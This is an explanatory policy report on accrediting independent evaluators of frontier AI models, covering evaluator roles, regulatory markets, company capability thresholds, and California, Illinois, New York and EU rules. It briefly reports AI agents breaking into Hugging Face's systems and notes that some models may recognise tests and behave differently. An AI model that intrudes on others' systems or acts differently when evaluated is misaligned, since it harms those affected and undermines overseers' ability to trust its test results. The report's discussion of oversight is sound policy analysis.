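# Accrediting Independent AI Evaluators Against Common Capability Thresholds

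## What would it mean to accredit an AI evaluator?

Accrediting AI evaluators is a proposed way to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI. A public or recognised body would examine outside testing organisations and approve those it found competent and independent. The approved organisations would then test new models against industry-wide standards. The proposal concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. At present, developers of these models mostly decide for themselves which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and who may check the result.

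Other industries have long had similar arrangements. Private accountants audit a company's books, while public authorities write the rules and act against negligent auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat financial auditing as perhaps the richest precedent for AI, as much for its failures (Enron, Wirecard) as for its successes.

### Tests, audits and thresholds

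An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. An audit checks a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard, and it may include evaluations. For example, an evaluator might establish that a model gives little help with designing a pathogen, while an auditor would also want to know who inside the company can copy the model and who has the authority to delay a release. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but misjudges the risk the company poses as a whole.

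Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capability: training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's other safeguards.

Rules for frontier models use two kinds of threshold. A scope threshold decides which models or developers a rule covers, usually by something easy to count, such as the computing power used in training or the company's revenue. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which further duties apply. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will pass a scope threshold, but people can only learn whether it has passed a capability threshold by testing it. The quality of the answer depends heavily on who tests it.

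### The four roles

Somebody has to write a standard that sets the capability thresholds, minimum tests and security requirements. An accreditor decides which evaluators are good enough to apply that standard, supervises them and withdraws approval from those that fall short. The evaluator tests the model and reports the result. The developer gives the evaluator access to the model and has to act on the result.

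Brundage and colleagues propose that government set baseline standards and accredit or supervise the auditors, while private organisations do most of the auditing. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep experts or to match the companies' pace, but that a purely private system would lack democratic accountability. They also see some value in not concentrating power over AI in one institution.

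In practice, the roles sometimes overlap. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test models before release, and CAISI also develops standards. One organisation can hold two of the roles without obvious harm. Some combinations cause problems, especially when the developer also writes the standard, because it can then set thresholds that its own model will not reach.

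### One model, from training to a published finding

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron. The training run will use more computing power than the scope threshold, so the developer knows in advance that the rules will cover the model. It signs contracts with two accredited evaluators, one for biology and one for cyberattacks, because neither is accredited for both.

Partway through training, the biology evaluator tests an intermediate version of Heron to see how quickly the relevant skills are improving. When training ends, it receives a version that the developer has not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals can hide what the model is able to do. The testers then try to get the model's best performance by using better prompts, software tools and sometimes further training. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look weaker than it is. The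 evaluator runs the minimum tests in the standard, adds some of its own, and compares the results with the threshold, which is whether Heron could seriously help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon.

More duties apply once the model crosses the threshold, but nobody has done anything wrong at this point. The developer adds its safeguards, and the evaluator tries to defeat them. The evaluator finds one way around the model's refusals, the developer fixes the fault, and the evaluator tests again.

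The evaluator then writes its report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the developer be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and that the board and in some cases the regulator see the full text while the public reads a redacted version. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. The published finding on Heron therefore gives the exact version, the access and time the evaluator had, the result, and the changes that would make the finding out of date, such as connecting the model to laboratory equipment. Some months later, the accreditor reviews the evaluator's files and decides whether its accreditation should stand.

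The evaluator supplies a finding but never decides whether the developer may release Heron. Any power to act on that finding has to come from a law or a contract.

### Registration, accreditation, licensing and certification

People use the terms registration, accreditation, licence and certification loosely, but they mean very different things. Registration puts an evaluator on a list and may require it to disclose its owners or address, but nobody has examined its work. Accreditation means that an authorised body has examined the evaluator and found it competent and independent enough for a defined kind of work, so accreditation for biology does not cover cyberattacks. A licence is permission to do the work at all. Certification is a judgement about the product or company being evaluated. In the invented case, the evaluators hold accreditation, and Heron might receive a certificate.

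Real proposals often combine these. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes schemes in which the state licenses "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which compete to certify developers. An IVO needs permission to operate and issues verdicts on others, but whether anyone has checked its competence depends on what the state requires before granting the licence. The public learns very little when a developer announces a test by a "registered" evaluator.

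### Regulatory markets

Much of the idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, itself a frontier developer. They released a first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), in December 2019, when GPT-2 was the leading public language model. A law journal published their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), in 2026.

The proposal responds to two problems. Legislatures and regulators lack the technical ability to turn broad legal duties into workable requirements for AI, which is called the technical deficit. Handing the job to industry standards bodies creates a democratic deficit, because choices about acceptable risk are choices about values, and voters cannot hold a standards committee to account for them. Under the proposal, government sets the outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators, for-profit or non-profit,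 develop methods of achieving them. Regulated companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. Regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency, since each must show that it meets the government's outcomes to keep its licence.

In their worked example, a government wants to reduce the risk that people misuse frontier models to make biological weapons. It announces a date by which developers must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which tests models by trying to make them produce harmful output. An expert group judges licence applicants against a general principle, roughly that their work should justify high confidence that a model cannot be made to help non-state actors produce recognised bioterror toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, revisit that definition often at first, and over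 time add qualitative requirements or specific metrics.

The example also shows where the theory fits frontier models awkwardly. For self-driving cars, Hadfield and Clark suggest thresholds for accident rates, and a government can count accidents and trace an excess to one regulator's clients. Biological attacks are too rare for the same check. An accreditor therefore has to judge an evaluator mainly by its methods and skill, because outcomes will provide almost no evidence for years. That seems a good reason to have shared tests and thresholds, which at least let an accreditor compare two evaluators on the same task.

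Hadfield and Clark concede two further weaknesses. Private regulators that want business may help their clients cheat, and the only real protection is a government able and willing to revoke their licences. Competition may also fail if an industry has only two or three companies, because each regulator needs several clients and a real chance of losing them. Frontier AI has few companies, so it may not meet that condition.

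AI Frontiers traces the proposal's later development through the policy writer Dean Ball, who compared his version to bank supervision, to the non-profit Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* presents California's SB 813 as an application of the proposal, with public bodies setting safety outcomes and competing private certifiers writing the detailed standards. Two certifiers could then apply different tests to similar models, a problem that common capability thresholds would prevent. AI Frontiers objects that developers would still choose their certifiers. It prefers mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the accuracy of their assessments.

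### The developers' own thresholds

Capability thresholds came from AI companies' own safety policies. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a published policy stating which capabilities would be too dangerous without stronger protection, and the first company piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

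Governments then gave the practice a common form at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced the commitments jointly with South Korea in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and publish a safety framework by the following summit in France. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

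The commitments are voluntary. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and uses results from independent evaluators "as appropriate". Six of the original sixteen signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) do not appear on METR's list of companies with a published policy, although the deadline passed in early 2025.

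METR's extracts on weapons show that existing policies are hard to compare. Anthropic's threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", covered models that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was based on additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. A model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds. That agreement amounts to an admission that separate company thresholds would not be enough.

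### Why have outsiders check?

Even a well-drawn threshold is of little use to the public if only the developer reports whether a model has crossed it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said at the same workshop that there was no clear framework for telling which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. Accreditation mostly addresses Ahmad's problem, and helps with Chowdhury's only if someone other than the developer also writes the standard.

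Outside evaluators already test AI models, but on the developers' terms. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, usually under confidential contracts, and that companies' reports sometimes did not name the evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a case from September 2026 in which SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model but got four. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

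The first argument for independent evaluation is about incentives. A developer wants to release its model quickly and also judges whether it is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a cautionary example, where excessive self-certification allowed commercial pressure to override safety concerns. Outsiders also bring specialist knowledge and scepticism that a close-knit team may lack, and an evaluator that works with several developers can notice patterns that no single developer would see. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is some direct evidence that outside testing can catch problems, but the claim that accreditation would improve such testing remains an inference from other industries.

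The most serious doubt concerns the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalise results beyond the test setting. Some models now seem able to recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. An accreditor can require evaluators to use the best available methods, but it cannot ensure that those methods are good enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, and its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Accrediting evaluators who rely on weak tests might well be worse than having no accreditation, if it makes buyers and regulators less careful.

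### July to November 2026

The question interested mainly specialists until July 2026, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 12 August, state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors, according to *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026).

In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would also have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The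 signatories had accepted outside evaluation in principle, but this left open who would count as independent and what standard evaluators would measure against.

Those gaps showed as soon as the promises became contracts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?", though her firm sells accredited assurance and has a commercial interest in the answer. In mid-November OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they spoke to. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to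 deepen the relationships over time.

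## What do existing laws require of outside AI evaluators?

By early December 2026, few governments had required frontier developers to undergo outside assessment. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The European Union expects external evaluations of the riskiest models, but under a voluntary code that exempts signatories in two situations. California has the most detailed rules for outside evaluators, but no California law requires developers to hire them. New York relies on disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, uses California's term for a government-approved evaluator.

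### California's disclosure law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut their models down. Several of those developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law*, 2026).

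The compromise was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in 2025. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

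SB 53 mentions outside evaluators only in its disclosure requirements. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and the report that accompanies a new model must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The developer must also explain which capability thresholds it uses, but it chooses them itself. The main advance on the voluntary policies of 2023 and 2024 is that the law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

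Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. Outsiders can check much less. Under the California Legislature's bill text, the state's public records law does not cover incident reports or assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models, so independent researchers cannot use that law to request them.

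### AB 1405: a compulsory register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register run by California's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, only those on the register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs "for compliance with state law".

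That definition may leave out much of the capability testing this report covers. Take Heron, the invented model from the first section. An auditor who checks whether Heron's developer followed its published framework is doing a covered audit, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. A biology evaluator who only measures how much Heron could help someone make a pathogen is examining the model rather than the developer's compliance, and probably does not need to register. The agency can issue regulations, which might settle the question. If it adopts the narrow reading, the register will list compliance auditors but could omit the organisations that test for dangerous capabilities.

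To register, an auditor supplies:

- its name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

The agency publishes this information with a registration number and a prominent statement that the state does not endorse the auditor. AB 1405 does not require the agency to examine competence before issuing a number. It is therefore registration in the strict sense, although it also imposes rules of conduct.

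Most of those rules concern independence. An auditor must refuse work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not audit a system that it designed or operated for the client. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as a conflict. While an audit lasts, the people working on it may not seek or negotiate a job with the client. The auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

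An auditor can negotiate a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, because the cooling-off period does not apply in that direction. Earlier drafts of the bill, including the April 2025 version examined in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months, but the legislature dropped that rule. This looks like a real weakness. Frontier developers pay well and hire from the same small pool of specialists as evaluators do, and an auditor who hopes to join a client soon has a reason to go easy on it.

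AB 1405 also specifies what an audit report must contain. The auditor must state the audit's scope and objectives, the results and the evidence for them, and measures that would reasonably fix any deficiency. If the company's own safety standards fall within the audit's scope, the auditor must describe whether the company followed them. The auditor must also disclose what it did not assess, including any material gaps in its evidence or access, and sign a dated statement that it complied with the law. It must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help an investigator reconstruct the audit after an accident.

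The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so if the auditor writes that it lacked access to important systems, the only reader may be the company that withheld the access.

Enforcement depends largely on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors are forbidden to punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but first it must give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

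The law has a separate route for licensed accountants. Those who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules, and they also count as meeting the report requirements if the report covers the required subject matter. The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses them, investigates complaints about them. The profession's standards are mature and cover competence, but accountants developed them for other work, and they give little guidance on whether someone can tell a well-run test of a language model from a poor one.

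### SB 813: voluntary designation as an IVO

The second law, SB 813, is closer to accreditation. Its final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets the same agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

The statute gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria. Applicants must submit their qualifications along with the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether applicants can assess risk, whether they have enough technical expertise, how they handle conflicts of interest and whether they are free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may take payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may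 depend on the result.

The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take into account failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The cybersecurity ground, which has no equivalent in AB 1405, is useful because an evaluator with deep access to a frontier model is an obvious target for thieves.

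SB 813 does not require IVOs to be accredited against common thresholds. Each applicant proposes its own methods, so two IVOs could test similar models differently and both keep their designation. The agency must study existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law does not require those groups to agree on a test or on a level of dangerous capability. It also does not provide for separate designations in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, though the agency could presumably create them.

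An IVO reports to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, along with any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to include findings about any model.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to be audited. SB 813 states that companies do not have to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Demand for IVOs would have to come from other sources, such as investors, customers or the fear of lawsuits.

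### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

The bill originally offered developers a much larger incentive to volunteer. In the 2025 version, the approved bodies were called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an MRO would certify that a developer exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. It could also decertify a model that failed its requirements. The Attorney General could not modify the plans under which MROs operated.

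LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers when someone sued over a certified model. Under such a presumption, the court generally starts by assuming that the defendant took proper care, and the injured person has to prove otherwise, which is hard when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

A presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. Certifiers would have been selling valuable legal protection as well as technical advice, and developers would have considered both when choosing between MROs. A lenient certifier could have harmed the public by missing a danger and also by making it harder for victims to recover their losses.

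The bill then changed several times. By January 2026, California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) described a version, sponsored by Fathom, that would create a state AI Standards and Safety Commission and replace MROs with IVOs. A later draft, analysed by the California Assembly, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", separate from checks of compliance with state law. That standard might eventually have included shared capability tests. The final law has neither the commission nor the advanced standard. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August 2026.

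Only one sentence of the liability protection remains. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action. The developer can present its audit, the injured person can argue that the auditor missed the problem, and the court decides how much weight to give the audit. Mondaq's legal guide to the two laws says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

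The sentence could also hurt a developer. If an audit found a serious fault and the company released its model without fixing it, the audit would be good evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning a thorough audit, particularly as SB 813 creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. Dropping the presumption was probably right while the tests are immature, but it left developers with little reason to volunteer.

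### The dispute over missing standards

Business groups objected to AB 1405 largely because auditors had no settled standard to apply. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier draft that August, warning of fragmented standards. Under such standards, a company selling one product in many places could face a different audit in each, pay several sets of fees and possibly get conflicting results.

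Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce went further at a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, calling the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging an auditor's quality. She argued that a register without them would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, answered that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. He called the bill a good first step.

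Ellerveld's comparison explains why audits are useful but does not address fragmentation. The final texts of AB 1405 and SB 813 address it more directly. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit frameworks as far as practicable and to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet its requirements. Mondaq points out that a company would still need to compare the old audit with the California requirements and fill any gaps, so acceptance is not automatic.

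This should limit duplication. It does not answer Bennett's objection, because AB 1405's duty to follow recognised standards applies only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Standards exist for ordinary corporate controls, but an auditor deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would find conflicting company policies and no accepted pass mark.

### The governor's order and its dates

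On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, directing the agency to carry them out ahead of the statutory deadlines. Under the order, the agency must publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires.

Published accounts conflict on the register's new date. Mondaq's main text gives 1 May 2027, but its list of deadlines gives 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also reports 1 December, for "key work" on the register. December is more likely, partly because AB 1405 allowed the agency until January 2029 and Mondaq says the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

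The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029, because an executive order can speed up an agency's work but cannot change a statute. For roughly a year before then, some auditors may be able to register while others still work legally without registering. The criteria for IVOs are not due until May 2027, so any developer that announces an audit by a California-designated IVO before the agency publishes them is mistaken or misleading the public.

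The order also asked whether California should go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas under study:

- placing an IVO inside each frontier developer to carry out regular audits;
- having safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate;
- requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism whose effectiveness an IVO would verify;
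- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack.

Newsom's order did not require companies to install a shutdown mechanism, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). State officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law.

### What the experts recommended in November

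The outside experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House Chief Digital Officer; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who developed the idea of regulatory markets. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced them on 23 September, which left them less than eight weeks.

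On 18 November, Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which is dated 16 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all frontier developers instead of letting each company write its own. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and assess models continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators unredacted findings.

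That would close most of the gaps in SB 813. Developers could no longer decline an assessment, and the state would see the findings about each model. The division of labour follows Hadfield's regulatory markets. But IVOs could still write tests that differ widely in strictness unless the state's baseline includes specific capability thresholds.

The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise. The report recommends only that California consider having officials assign evaluations, instead of letting developers hire their own auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the work continues.

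The recommended shutdown power is separate from the evaluator's role. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and they would have to lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened. Developers would also have to show in advance that they could shut down their large systems.

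Other recommendations would give the state more information. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI. A surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge makes sense only if audits are compulsory, because under the current voluntary system it would give developers another reason not to commission them.

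None of this is law. The legislature would have to pass it, and members could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", a phrase that does not mention compulsory verification. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not commit to the details.

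### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, a step California has only recommended. It also imposes disclosure duties that CalMatters describes as similar to those in SB 53. Mondaq calls California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, which implies that Illinois has no state register or licence for auditors. California is preparing to approve auditors, but nobody is required to hire them. The two states' approaches might complement each other if Illinois companies choose auditors with a California designation, though neither state can count on that.

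An annual audit is often enough to check whether a company trains its staff, keeps its records and follows its own procedures. But frontier developers release several models a year, and a new model could pass a dangerous threshold weeks after the auditor leaves. An annual audit therefore cannot replace an evaluation of each significant model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely resembles California's SB 53. Both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but New York's deadline for reports is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. The RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose their approach to third-party assessment, but not to obtain an assessment. Developers must register with a state office, but the Act does not create a register of evaluators.

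### The European Union

The EU's rules have two layers, the first of which is the AI Act, a binding law. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods and document its attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act allows those tests to be internal or external.

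The second layer is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show regulators that its own methods are adequate. The Code's safety and security chapter contains the most explicit rule anywhere on when a frontier developer needs an outside evaluator.

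By default, external evaluators test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. The Code focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets their work exposes them to. The Code also sets standards for the access they should receive.

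A developer can do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. Suppose Heron's developer releases a smaller version that scores no higher than Heron on relevant benchmarks and has no known design difference that might raise the risk. A second full external evaluation would achieve little. But quick benchmarks can miss a new ability, and the developer is the first to judge whether the two models are comparable.

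The other exception applies when the developer starts looking for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot appoint any. It may then continue without an external evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exception is reasonable while competent evaluators are scarce, since a strict rule could stop a release because a few small organisations were busy. But it also gives developers an incentive to offer poor terms or a rushed schedule, since they may then find that nobody suitable applies. The Code has no accreditor, so the developer initially decides who is qualified. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it easier to check a developer's claim that none were available, because regulators could ask those on the list whether the developer had approached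 them and what it had offered.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and it can fine developers that break the rules. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The power to evaluate models lets a public authority choose the evaluator, but it is meant for investigating problems and does not provide a routine test before every release.

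The Code goes further than the American laws on capability thresholds, but it doesn't set common ones. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. The companies choose where each tier begins, as they do in their voluntary policies.

The table compares the enacted rules as they stood in early December 2026.

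| Law | Who is covered | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Who approves the evaluator? | Does it name capability thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | No, but large developers must disclose their use of third parties | Nobody | No; each large developer publishes its own |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law on AI | No | The Government Operations Agency registers auditors without endorsing them | No |
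| California SB 813 | Auditors who apply to become IVOs | No | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, annual audits from 2028 | Apparently no state approval scheme | Apparently left to developers, as in SB 53 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | Nobody | No; each developer publishes its own |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Under the Code, yes for signatories, with two exceptions; the Act alone allows internal testing | The developer selects evaluators who meet the Code's criteria; the Commission can appoint its own experts | No common ones; signatories define their own tiers |

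## When should a model's capabilities trigger heavier scrutiny?

Existing laws define their scope with exact figures, but leave each developer to choose its own capability thresholds, which are much harder to write.

### Counting computing power and money

The most detailed federal figures are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill would require only the higher of its two tiers of developer to hire an IVO. Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June.

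| Law or proposal | Computing operations used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | No test |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Above 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Above 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
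| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending |

Regulators like these measures because they can check them before anyone tests the model. A developer estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the run uses, and the length of the run. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. That gives 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so the run will pass 10²⁶ operations after about 58 days. An official could compare the estimate with chip purchases and electricity bills, and take revenue from audited accounts.

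The FRONTIER Act covers only laboratories that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so one that spent $12 billion on research but sold nothing would fall outside both of its tiers. Anthropic's proposal would cover that laboratory because meeting either threshold is enough. A year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the company had suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, a fifth of its 2026 figure. Anthropic is well above both figures, so the increase mostly spares its smaller competitors.

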